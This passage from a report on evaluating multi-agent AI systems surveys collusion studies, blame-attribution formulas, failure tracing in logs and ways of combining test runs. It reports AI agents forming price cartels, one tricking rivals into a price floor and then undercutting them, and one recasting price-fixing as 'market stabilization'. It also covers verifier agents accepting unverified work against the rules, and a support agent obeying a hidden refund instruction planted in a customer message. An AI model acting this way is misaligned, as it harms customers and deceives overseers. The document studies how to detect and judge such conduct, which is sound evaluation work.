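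Removing an agent from a simulation shows how its presence affects the other actors, but not whether a different agent in its place would have the same effect. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 ended with an average of $10,537 alone and $7,930 in the Arena against Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Having two competitors therefore reduced its average balance by $2,607. To learn whether GPT-6 Sol is an unusually harmful competitor, evaluators would have to give its machine to another model and see how Grok does.

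#### Replacing one colluder

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) made such comparisons from saved histories. Two agents each check a different piece of code for bugs, and then each votes to accept or reject the other's check. An agent may accept only if it has seen its partner's complete log, but the log is thousands of characters long and the channel carries only 200 at a time, for two rounds. Rejecting is therefore the only vote that follows the rule. Agents are rewarded for judging the work correctly, and accepting usually earns a higher reward. Once a pair had twice accepted each other's unverified work, Cahyono saved the history and resumed it in several ways, with 45 histories and 1,325 runs in all.

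In one version, a fresh agent with no memory replaced one of the two while the reward continued. In another, both agents were fresh. The table shows how often the pair was again accepting each other's unverified work within five episodes:

| Model | One colluder kept | Both agents fresh |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

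The colluder and its replacement are the same model, so the difference for GPT-6-Luna and Gemini comes from the memory of what happened before. An evaluation of one agent's external effect should therefore specify the agent's memory as well as its model.

The DeepSeek result shows that an agent's external effect is zero when the baseline does the same harm, however large that harm is. Keeping the colluder made no measurable difference because fresh DeepSeek agents always end up colluding too.

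Cahyono also replaced one colluder with a newcomer after stopping the reward. The newcomer never accepted unverified work, so mutual acceptance stopped. The remaining colluder still accepted unverified work in 73% of its votes with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. A group measure that counts mutual acceptance would show the problem as solved, even though a conduct criterion would still detect the remaining colluder.

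#### Groups that work together

The natural comparison for cooperating agents is one agent working alone. *MASTraceBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines *collaboration gain* as the group's score minus the single agent's score. It also records what each member proposed before the discussion, because the final score can hide the discussion's effect.

In one task, the group plans routes for three robots, and the score is the share that reach their goals. Suppose the final plan scores 66.7%. If every member's first plan scored 33.3%, the discussion produced a better plan than any member started with. If one member started with a perfect plan and the other two with plans that scored 33.3%, the group lost the right answer. That member's final proposal shows whether they gave up the perfect plan during the discussion, perhaps under peer pressure, or kept it and the procedure for combining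 proposals dropped it.

Across six tasks, with Qwen3-32B in every role, the groups' answers rarely beat the best initial proposal. Discussion tended to lift weak proposals towards the best one, while strong proposals seldom improved and sometimes got worse. An evaluator who looked only at the collaboration gain could mistake it for joint problem-solving, although much of the gain came from members adopting an answer one of them already had.

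### Reading transcripts for effects that nobody listed

Measures and comparisons detect only what someone thought to measure. A human or language model judge can instead read the full record of a run and look for anything that went wrong between the actors.

Vending-Bench scores models by the money they make, so a model that forms a cartel may look like a good shopkeeper. The models' emails, notes and reasoning reveal more about how they made it. According to Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. The refusals are Opus 5.5's own conduct, but some of the change could be due to different rivals. Opus 5.5 played against two models that did not collude either, while Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* describes Opus 5 competing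 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which did make price agreements.

A transcript can also show which agent initiated collusion. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena games in which only Claude Fable 5 initiated price collusion, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never accepted. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

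Judges miss some effects, however. Lee's firms had no way to send messages, so a judge looking for an agreement would find none. An effect may also be spread over several logs that each look harmless, so the judge needs a single chronological record. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that price-fixing was unethical and illegal, but later reasoned that a pricing agreement could pass as "market stabilization". A judge that sampled only the first passage would have cleared Fable 5. Evaluators can estimate how much a judge misses by planting known effects in some transcripts and counting how many the judge finds.

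Hindsight creates the opposite risk, because a judge that knows the market ended with high prices may see a plan in every earlier price rise. Andon Labs guards against this when judging lies. Because models often misremember prices, it counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. A similar rule for collusion could require that the agent knew its rivals' prices and expected them to follow. Even then, stated reasoning is imperfect evidence. Lee treats the models' written plans only as description because they may not reflect what produced the models' actions.

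A judge with no fixed list of criteria will also find something odd in almost any long transcript. It seems fairer to write a criterion for such an effect and test it on new runs than to fail the agent on the run that suggested it.

#### Petri with several targets

In Petri, an auditor model stages a situation for the agent under test. An extension of Petri puts every participant under test. The auditor has a separate channel to each participant, chooses who goes next and passes messages between them. Evaluators decide who may talk to whom, so they can set up, for instance, a boss with subordinates or a group of equals.

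In one example, three agents of equal standing have to agree on a sensitive decision, such as whether to release some information. The auditor watches whether two who agree wear down the third, and whether any of them manipulates the others. A separate judge then scores each agent, so an agent that manipulated the others can fail while one that argued honestly passes. But the example has no score for the group. Two agents might sincerely argue for a harmful release and the third might politely defer to them. All three would then receive mild verdicts even though the group made a harmful decision.

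Every message between the targets passes through the auditor, so the test also needs a validity condition requiring the auditor to relay messages faithfully. If the auditor softens an objection, it helps cause the agreement that follows.

### Turning a group effect into a criterion for one agent

#### A limit on the external effect

Evaluators could require, for example, that the other actors do at most 5% worse with the agent than with a reference agent. This criterion covers harm by any method, including methods nobody foresaw. However, the result depends on which other actors are counted and which reference agent is used, and an agent that competes fairly can still fail.

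Scoring agents by their external effect also fails when no single agent is necessary for the harm. Suppose five agents vote on whether to release confidential information, the majority decides, and all five vote yes. Replacing any one of them with a careful agent makes the vote four to one, and the information is still released. Each agent therefore has an external effect of zero, and all five pass. To hold them accountable, evaluators need a conduct criterion or a formal way to divide the blame.

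#### A ban on a type of message or act

A rule such as "never propose or accept a price agreement" is easy to explain and applies whatever the other actors do. Opus 5 would fail it and Opus 5.5 would pass. An agent can also fail when its agreement has no lasting effect. Dagens reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 per drink, then immediately charged $2.14 itself. Customers may have gained from the trick, but an agent that proposes a cartel to one partner will probably propose it to others, so it seems right to fail the agent.

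The main objection is that groups can collude without the banned act. Lee's firms exchanged no messages, and their instructions did not mention coordination or rivals' strategies. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes pricing agents that charged more than the competitive price under two prompts, neither of which included an instruction to collude, though prices were lower when the prompt stated that a lower price can sell more. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that some agents kept prices high even when the goods were identical and the cheapest seller won every sale. Standard learning algorithms usually compete prices down in that setting.

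A ban on leading prices upwards may penalize the wrong firm. In Lee's mixed markets, it would fail Gemini, which opened with the highest price and settled highest, but pass DeepSeek and Claude, which profited from Gemini's lead. Both priced a few cents below Gemini and earned more than it did, with DeepSeek earning the most.

#### A verdict on the whole group

Evaluators can also pass or fail all the members together, for example by requiring a collusion index below 0.2. This suits a team of agents that one company builds and runs, because the company can change any of them. When the members belong to different organisations, this fails agents that did nothing wrong. GPT-5.5, which refused every invitation to collude, would fail along with Fable 5. There may also be nobody who can act on the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study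 for the Australian government, warns that interactions between organisations' agents can produce failures beyond any one organisation's controls.

Every agent may pass individually while the group fails. In Lee's market, four Claude firms would each satisfy a ban on price agreements and a requirement to make a profit, but their combined profit was 79% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. It would be wrong to average the four passes into a pass for the market, or to change them to fails afterward under a rule that no agent had broken. Evaluators should report both the individual passes and the group's failure, and present the failure as a finding about that combination of agents under those market rules.

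Changing the rules may then be the remedy. In Cahyono's experiment, a penalty of 10 points for each unverified acceptance did not significantly affect the pairs' collusion. Once the channel could carry complete logs, agents that had been colluding rejected deliberately faulty work in 133 of 135 cases, about as reliably as agents with no memory of colluding.

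## Dividing responsibility for a shared outcome

When several actors contributed to a bad result, the simplest test of one actor's responsibility is whether the result would have changed if that actor had acted differently. This counterfactual test fails in two common situations.

Suppose a customer is abroad and has no mobile data. The agent has to enable roaming on the account, and the customer has to turn off airplane mode. The agent forgets to enable roaming, and the customer leaves airplane mode on but claims to have turned it off. Either error alone would keep the phone offline, so correcting only one changes nothing. By the simple test of whether correcting one party's error would have changed the outcome, neither the agent nor the customer is responsible.

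Suppose two cars approach a junction and neither brakes. Either driver could have prevented the crash by braking, so each is fully responsible under the test. That may be a fair judgement of their driving, but it doesn't divide the blame between them, because their shares add up to 200%.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a degree of responsibility:

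degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before this actor's choice decides the outcome. In the phone call, the agent's choice decides the outcome once the customer has turned airplane mode off. That is one change, so *k* is 1 and the agent has a degree of 1/2, as does the customer. At the junction, each driver's choice already decides the outcome, so *k* is 0 and each driver has a degree of 1.

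The formula also applies to the five agents who all voted to release confidential information, none of whom could have changed the result alone. Two of the others would have to switch before one agent's vote became decisive, so each agent's degree is 1/3. In a three-to-two vote, each agent in the majority would have a degree of 1. The degree measures how close an actor came to deciding the outcome, but it isn't a share of the outcome, since the five agents' degrees add up to 5/3.

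### Shortfalls and shares

To get shares that add up, evaluators need to know how much there is to divide. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, treat the actors as a team with a common goal. Each actor follows a policy, a rule for choosing its actions, and *J*(π) is the reward that the team can expect from its joint policy π. If π* is the best joint policy, then:

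total shortfall Δ = *J*(π*) − *J*(π)

The *marginal shortfall* Δᵢ of actor *i* is the improvement that *i* could have made with everyone else's policy held fixed. The shortfall Δ_S of a group *S* is defined in the same way.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain or cost, combines these quantities. Imagine correcting the actors one at a time in a random order and noting how much the result improves at each correction. An actor's share is its average improvement over all possible orders:

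shareᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × (Δ_{S with *i*} − Δ_S)

The sum covers every group *S* that leaves out *i*, and *n* is the number of actors. For two actors, this becomes:

share₁ = ½ Δ₁ + ½ (Δ − Δ₂)

Let a good outcome be worth 1 and a bad one 0. The two examples then give:

| | Phone call: either error was enough | Junction: either driver could have prevented the crash |
|---|---|---|
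| Result as it happened | 0 | 0 |
| Result if only one actor is corrected | 0 | 1 |
| Result if both are corrected | 1 | 1 |
| Total shortfall | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal shares | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Degrees of responsibility | ½ + ½ = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Shapley shares | ½ + ½ = 1 | ½ + ½ = 1 |

In the phone call, only the second correction changes the outcome, whereas at the junction only the first one does. Each actor is equally likely to come first, so each gets half of the responsibility in both cases. Each of the five voters would get a fifth.

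In a larger team, the sum of the marginal shares can be even further from the shortfall. In one experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues, four agents all made the wrong choice at every step, and the team succeeded at a step only if enough of them chose correctly. When one correct choice was enough, each agent could have eliminated the shortfall alone, so the marginal shares added up to four times the shortfall. When the team needed two correct choices, the marginal shares were zero. The Shapley shares added up to the shortfall every time.

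Shapley shares take more work to compute. With 10 actors there are 1,024 groups, and with language models each group may need many runs. The method also requires the best joint policy, which nobody can compute for a support call. Evaluators would have to use competent behaviour as the benchmark instead, and the shares would depend on whose behaviour they chose.

### Four properties that conflict

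Four requirements for dividing blame each seem reasonable:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total shortfall.
- Symmetry: actors that contribute equally to the shortfall get equal shares.
- Invariance: an actor gets no blame if correcting it would never help, whichever others were also corrected.
- Performance monotonicity: an actor does not get more blame for switching to a policy that gives an equal or better result, with the others held fixed.

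Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy all four. Marginal shares lack efficiency, and Shapley shares lack performance monotonicity.

An invented example shows how the Shapley value can punish an improvement. Two robots can earn 10 points by carrying a table together, or one of them can earn 1 point by carrying the only chair. Robot B stands idle. If Robot A waits at the table, the team scores 0, and if A carries the chair, the team scores 1. A's share of the blame is:

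- waiting at the table: ½ × 1 + ½ × (10 − 10) = 0.5
- carrying the chair: ½ × 0 + ½ × (9 − 0) = 4.5

A's blame rises ninefold when it goes for the chair, which is the only useful thing it can do alone. This makes some sense, because B can then no longer rescue the table. But a developer who trained A to minimise its Shapley share would get a robot that waits for B even if B never comes.

The same problem appeared in a simulated grid where one agent steered and a second could override it by taking a penalty. The second agent chose its policy using a model of the first agent's behavior, and it should have received the least blame when that model was correct. Marginal shares produced this result, but Shapley shares did not.

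As a compromise, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose *average participation*. It takes the shortfall of every possible group, splits it equally among the members who affect it, and averages over the groups. It never assigns more than the total shortfall, and it satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity. But it may leave much of the shortfall unassigned. In the phone call, its formula would assign 1/6 each to the agent and the customer, and the other two-thirds to nobody.

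For judging a single agent, performance monotonicity seems the most important of the four, because developers will train their agents to improve the score. Efficiency matters more to someone who has to explain a whole accident.

All these methods assume that the evaluator knows each actor's policy. In practice, the evaluator must estimate the policies from a limited number of runs. In the experiments, Shapley shares calculated from rough estimates typically assigned an agent too much blame. A more cautious method gives each actor the lowest share consistent with the evidence. This is called *Blackstone consistency*, after the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Its drawback is that it assigns less total blame as uncertainty grows.

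### Knowledge and the cost of doing better

The shares so far ignore what an actor knew and what a better choice would have cost. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start from an earlier formula for one actor that includes both:

blameworthiness = δ × (*N* − extra cost) / *N*

Here δ is how much less likely the bad outcome would have been under an alternative action, as the actor saw it. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost than the action taken. *N* is larger than any of the costs and determines how much they count. The actor's blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives.

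Suppose a second check would have reduced an agent's chance of paying a wrong invoice from 50% to 10%, at a cost of 20, with *N* set to 100. The agent's blameworthiness for skipping the check is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the check had cost 90, its blameworthiness would be 0.04.

The formula has the same weakness as the simple test when there are many actors. In the paper's example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least 10 fishermen overfish. Each fisherman expects at least 10 others to overfish, so each believes holding back would make almost no difference. All 100 overfish and the fish die out, but the formula assigns each fisherman a blameworthiness close to zero.

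Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group first, by asking how hard it would have been for the fishermen to coordinate. The group bears little blame if no two of them speak the same language, since coordinating would have been very hard, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members. By this reasoning, five agents that could have discussed their vote on the confidential information are more to blame than five that voted in isolation, even if both groups voted the same way.

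In a second example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no and the bill fails. One of them believed that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, and switching her own vote would have cost her 2,000. Her blameworthiness is 0.073, but it would be 0.120 if switching had cost 500. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still has a blameworthiness of 0.022, presumably because she could have helped pressure the others.

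An actor's beliefs shouldn't always count in its favour. A drunk driver, for example, may sincerely believe that it is safe to drive. Friedenberg and Halpern allow evaluators to use the beliefs that the actor ought to have had. For an AI agent, these would be the beliefs of a competent agent with the same evidence.

Not everyone accepts that group blame can be divided. The philosopher David Cooper compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and can't be split into a portion due to each. The law sometimes avoids division too. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full damages from any one of the liable parties, who must then try to recover part of the money from the rest. This makes the two full shares at the junction less strange, since they show who can be made to pay and leave the division for later.

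### Causing, allowing and knowing

Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, use categories instead of fractions. An actor can be responsible for an avoidable outcome in three ways:

- Active responsibility: the actor's choices guaranteed the outcome, whatever the others did. The agent that forgot roaming is an example.
- Passive responsibility: the actor could have prevented the outcome, given what the others did. Both drivers at the junction are examples.
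- Contributive responsibility: the actor belonged to a group whose choices guaranteed the outcome, and without this actor's choices the rest of the group would not have guaranteed it.

The last category, contributive responsibility, covers cases that the other two miss. Three men push a car off a cliff, although two would have been enough. No man could have done or stopped it alone, but any two of them form a group that needed both members to push the car off. The five voters are in the same position, because any three of them form a majority. For every avoidable outcome, at least one actor bears contributive responsibility.

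These categories describe causes, but *knowing* responsibility also requires that the actor knew what its choices would lead to. For knowing active responsibility, the outcome must follow from the actor's choices in every starting situation it considered possible. If the agent didn't turn on roaming because the account record wrongly showed it as enabled, the agent caused the failure unknowingly.

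Requiring knowledge makes no difference to passive or contributive responsibility in this model, because the actors always consider the true situation possible, along with every plan the others might follow. Parker and colleagues would prefer to require that the outcome was reasonably likely from the actor's point of view, but their model has no probabilities. An evaluator who applied the model strictly would hold a driver responsible for failing to guard against every possible move by every other car.

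The definitions can also assign too much responsibility to cautious agents. If two cars at a junction both wait for the whole run, each is actively and knowingly responsible for its own failure to cross, since a car that never moves is certain not to cross. That result is reasonable if the junction is otherwise empty, but not if a car waits because the traffic never leaves a gap, since it may well have had no safe alternative.

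### Unequal abilities

Actors may also differ in what they are able to prevent. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, put two cars at a snowy junction. If Car 1 brakes, it fails to stop 20% of the time. Car 2 fails to stop 60% of the time. Neither brakes, and they crash. The chance of a crash is:

- 1 if neither brakes
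- 0.6 if only Car 2 brakes
- 0.2 if only Car 1 brakes
- 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both brake

Even perfect conduct leaves a 12% risk, so only 0.88 of the crash is anyone's responsibility. The Shapley shares are:

- Car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Both drivers made the same choice, but Car 1 bears more of the responsibility because braking would have been more likely to work.

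The unequal shares seem right for two drivers caught in unexpected snow, but they give manufacturers a bad incentive. If Car 1's brakes were as poor as Car 2's, the formula would give each car 0.32, half of Car 1's current share. Evaluators who judge the whole vehicle can avoid this by using a reference car with adequate brakes. The unequal shares make more sense for judging a driving program that has no control over the quality of the brakes.

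### Excuses

An actor may make a sensible choice that turns out badly. Suppose a cleaning robot has to choose between two routes to the bins, and a customer is about to block one of them, but the robot cannot know which. If it takes the route that gets blocked, an accuser can point out afterwards that the other one was open.

*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) lets the robot answer with an excuse. The robot has a *weak excuse* if the others could have acted in a way that made its choice turn out better than the accuser's alternative. It has one here, because the customer might have blocked the other route. An actor with no such excuse bears *inexcusable* responsibility. To be sure of avoiding this, an actor should never choose an option when some alternative would do at least as well whatever the others did, and better in some cases.

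Weak excuses are easy to find. A car that pulls out in front of a lorry has one, because pulling out would have saved time if the lorry had turned off before the junction. A *strong excuse* requires a possible gain at least as large as the actual loss, so saving a few seconds would not excuse a crash. But strong excuses can produce circular verdicts. When the robot has three options, each may be condemned under some behaviour by the customer. Parker and colleagues therefore prefer weak excuses.

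Evaluators who know how the other actors are meant to behave can do better than either rule. They could accept an excuse only if it relies on behaviour that the scenario permits and that a competent agent would have had reason to expect. The lorry's sudden turn would then count as an excuse only if the lorry was signalling.

### Finding the decisive error in a log

Developers who build systems from several language-model agents need to assign responsibility for a failure so that they know which agent to repair. Most work on this looks for the *earliest decisive error*. An error is decisive if correcting that step alone, and letting the run continue from there, would have turned the failure into a success. Responsibility goes to the agent that made the earliest such error.

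Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a program can find this step. As Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe it, the benchmark has 184 logs of failed runs, in which experts agreed on the responsible agent and step after several rounds of discussion. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, a system that people designed by hand, and 126 come from teams that a program assembled. The table gives the share of logs in which each method found the right agent or the exact step:

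| Method | Agent, hand-designed | Step, hand-designed | Agent, assembled | Step, assembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Model reads the whole log (2025) | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Model reads step by step (2025) | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| CHIEF (2026) | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

In 2025, a model reading the whole log often identified the agent at fault, but on the assembled teams it found the step at fault less often than random guessing would. The 2026 methods are much better at finding the step, although people still quote the 2025 accuracy of about 14% as the state of the art.

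EMFA, the method by Liao and colleagues, starts where the failure becomes visible and traces back through the information that fed into it. It marks where errors entered, spread or were corrected, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeated themselves. This leaves at most four suspected causes. A language model judges whether a minimal repair of each one would have made the run succeed.

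The comparison with CHIEF is uncertain. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced CHIEF, reports 52.0% for steps in the assembled teams, which would put CHIEF ahead of EMFA. EMFA's best results came from GPT-4o, an old model, and its other tests used open-weight models, so the table does not show how well the strongest current models would do.

#### Problems with the definition

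Even a program that always found the earliest decisive error could assign blame unfairly. Suppose one agent misreads a date and a second agent, whose job is to check dates, misses the error. Either agent could have prevented the failure, so both errors are decisive, but the program would blame only the first agent. A checker could miss every mistake and never be blamed. Shapley shares would split the blame equally between the two agents.

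When either of two independent errors was enough to cause the failure, correcting only one would not have prevented it. No single step is then decisive, so nobody is to blame under the definition. A benchmark that requires exactly one answer per log cannot record this case.

The definition also depends on what counts as a correction. A brilliant first step, such as giving the right answer, could make almost any run succeed. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a recycling expert repeatedly fails to find the price of bottles on Wikipedia, and a validation expert then uses an assumed price. The paper attributes the decisive error to the validation expert, but the run would presumably have succeeded if the recycling expert had found the price at the earlier step. The verdict is reasonable only if failing to find the price was not an error. To decide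 that, evaluators need to know what a competent agent would have found.

In most of these methods, a language model reads the log and predicts what would have happened if a mistake had been corrected, but nobody tests the prediction by making the correction. Xia and colleagues warn that human annotators often disagree about such cases, so a program's accuracy partly measures its agreement with the annotators' judgments. They also found that programs often wrongly attribute failures to agents that check or retrieve information late in a run, when earlier mistakes first become visible. These agents were also among the most common actual causes of failure, so there is some reason to suspect them.

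Wang and colleagues add rules for cases that the definition leaves unclear. An agent is not responsible for an error that the system later corrected. When a planner and the agent carrying out its plans are stuck in a loop, the planner is to blame if it keeps giving the same instruction despite error messages, but the other agent is to blame if it keeps failing while the planner tries sensible changes. These rules judge what each agent did with the information it had, so they are closer to conduct criteria than to the counterfactual definition.

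### Running the alternative

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests alternatives to a step in an agent's run by restoring the run to the moment before that step, letting the same model choose again, and continuing to the end. It repeats this many times and measures how often the outcome is still bad.

In Shah's example, a support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund only carries out a decision already made, even though that step looks like the error.

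Suppose the model falls for the instruction 30% of the time. These are the results one would expect from replaying each step:

| Step chosen again | Runs that still end in a wrong refund |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30% |
| Decide to refund | 30% |
| Issue the refund | 100% |
| Write the confirmation | 100% |

Looking up the order appears as important as the decision, because restarting from the lookup also lets the model decide again. Shah therefore blames the *latest* step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference, which in this run is the decision. This rule is almost the reverse of blaming the earliest decisive error, and it can put the blame on the last agent that could have saved the run.

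Measuring the effect of a single step can also mislead when two errors were both necessary for the harm. Each error seems fully responsible if the other stays in place, so their effects add up to about 2, but each seems irrelevant if the other step is also chosen again, and the effects then add up to about 0. Shah's program estimates Shapley shares for such cases. In an artificial run with two necessary errors and one harmless step, the program divided a total of 0.91, giving the errors 0.44 and 0.45 and the harmless step about zero.

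Shah tested the method only on artificial runs with known answers. The method also needs simulated tools, since testers can't issue a real refund fifty times to see what happens. This requirement is less of a problem in a test that simulates the whole world.

A more basic limitation is that the method compares an agent with its own usual behaviour. If a model follows the hidden instruction every time, having it choose again changes nothing, so the method identifies no step as responsible. This means it can detect unlucky choices but misses consistent incompetence. To detect consistent incompetence, evaluators can use another of the program's operations, which replaces the model from a chosen step onwards. With a competent replacement, this becomes a reference-agent test that starts partway through the run.

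### Removing the customer

Evaluators can also remove a whole actor instead of changing one step. Barres and colleagues did this in the phone-support test by giving the agent the customer's tools as well as its own. When a customer shared control instead, GPT-4.1's score was 18 points lower, and the score of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, was 25 points lower, at 42%.

These drops measure the difficulty of working through somebody else, including the customer's mistakes. If the 6% rate of critical errors by simulated telecom customers also applied to these runs, those errors would explain at most about 6 of the 18 points. Most of the rest would then come from the agent's trouble guiding the customer and relying on the customer's reports, although the 6% rate is based on too few conversations to divide the drop precisely.

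Even without a customer, when it controlled everything, GPT-4.1 failed about half of the tasks, so its diagnosis and planning were weak too. In a further set of runs, Barres and colleagues kept the customer but gave the agent the plan, so it only had to get the repairs carried out, and a wrong diagnosis could not explain its failures.

Each comparison removes only one of the two difficulties, so the two improvements may not add up to the whole shortfall, for the same reason that marginal shares may not add up to the total. For example, if a task needs both a correct diagnosis and a clear explanation, an agent that is bad at both will gain little from help with only one.

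### What a verdict on one agent needs

An evaluator who has to pass or fail one agent can leave most of this division undone. With two actors, the Shapley share is the average of two differences, and each corresponds to a question that the evaluator can ask separately:

1. If the other actor behaved exactly as it did, would a competent agent have avoided the failure?
2. If the other actor had behaved correctly, would this agent still have failed?

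If the answer to the second question is yes, the agent's own error was enough to cause the failure, and the agent should fail even though the other actor also made a mistake. In the roaming example, the evaluator can repeat the call with a customer who actually turns airplane mode off. If the agent still forgets roaming, it fails. But the agent may check the account once the customer accurately reports that there is still no data. In that case, the false report in the original run hid evidence the agent needed, and that run is invalid unless a competent agent would have recognized the report as false.

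If only the first answer is yes, the agent missed a chance to make up for someone else's error. It should fail if a competent agent would have taken that chance. For example, a driver is expected to brake for a car that runs a red light, and a support agent is expected to ask what the status bar shows when a customer's story doesn't make sense.

A single vote would not have decided the result in either case, so the answer to both questions is no for each of the five voters. They can therefore fail only on a criterion that judges their conduct.

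Assigning fractions of the blame is useful when there is something to divide, such as compensation or the time that several teams will spend on repairs, but it is a poor basis for a pass mark. An agent whose error was enough to cause a failure gets half the blame if one other actor made an equally serious error, and a fifth if four others did. A fixed limit on blame would therefore make it easier for the agent to pass when more actors were at fault, even though its own conduct was the same.

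## From single runs to a pass or a fail

One run rarely shows whether an agent is good enough to use, because the agent may have been lucky or met an easy customer. Evaluators therefore run many scenarios, often several times each, and need a rule for combining the verdicts on these runs into one decision.

### Three rules for combining runs

Under an *average* rule, the agent passes if it passes at least a set share of its runs, such as 85%. An *all-of-k* rule counts a scenario as passed only if the agent passes all *k* repeats of it. Under a *veto*, the agent fails if it commits a single serious failure, such as disclosing another customer's data, regardless of its other results.

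The rules can favour different agents, as these three invented ones show:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Always passes nine scenarios in ten and never passes the tenth | Has a 90% chance in every run | Has a 95% chance in every run, but leaks data in 1 run in 200 |
| Average pass rate | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Scenarios passed in all of 8 repeats | 90% | 43% | 66% |
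| Veto | Pass | Pass | Fail, if the test is long enough to show a leak |

Agent C has the best average, but agent A is the most consistent. A company can also plan around A's weakness by sending the tenth kind of call to a person. It can't do the same with agent B, which may fail on any call.

#### All of k and at least one of k

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the name *pass^k* for the chance that all of *k* independent runs of a task succeed. For an agent with a 90% chance in every run, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. To estimate it from *n* runs of each task, of which *c* passed:

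pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, so the fraction is the share of groups of *k* runs in which every run passed. If an agent passes 6 of 8 runs and *k* is 2, the estimate is 15/28, or 54%. Squaring the observed pass rate of 75% would give 56%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this shortcut overestimates on average.

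Evaluators also have to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. In τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o passed about 61% of runs, and its measured pass^8 was about 25%. Raising the average pass rate to the eighth power gives only 2%, probably because GPT-4o solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that such differences between tasks can only raise pass^k above the average pass rate to the power k, and recommends treating a large gap between the two as a sign that the runs are not independent.

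The similarly named *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a pass@8 of 94%. Brooker (2026) calls the measure "exponentially forgiving". It suits work in which failed attempts do no harm and a reliable check can identify a successful one, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. It doesn't suit customer service, where wrongly cancelling a booking harms the customer even if another attempt would have succeeded. For agents that customers expect to work every time, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass^k.

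*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that both formulas assume earlier runs don't affect later ones. If one run cancels an order, the tester has to restore it before the next run.

With a simulated partner, the partner's mistakes can also lower the agent's pass^k. In the airline conversations that Barres and colleagues reviewed, 13% contained a critical error by the simulated customer. If every such error caused a failure and the errors were spread evenly over the tasks, a flawless agent would have a pass^8 of 0.87⁸, or about 33%. Evaluators should therefore remove invalid runs before calculating pass^k. The formula still works if each task has at least *k* valid runs left.

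#### Vetoes

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, so an agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks still scores 0.99. They leave safety out of the overall average and treat it as a hard constraint, so that good results elsewhere cannot make up for such harm.

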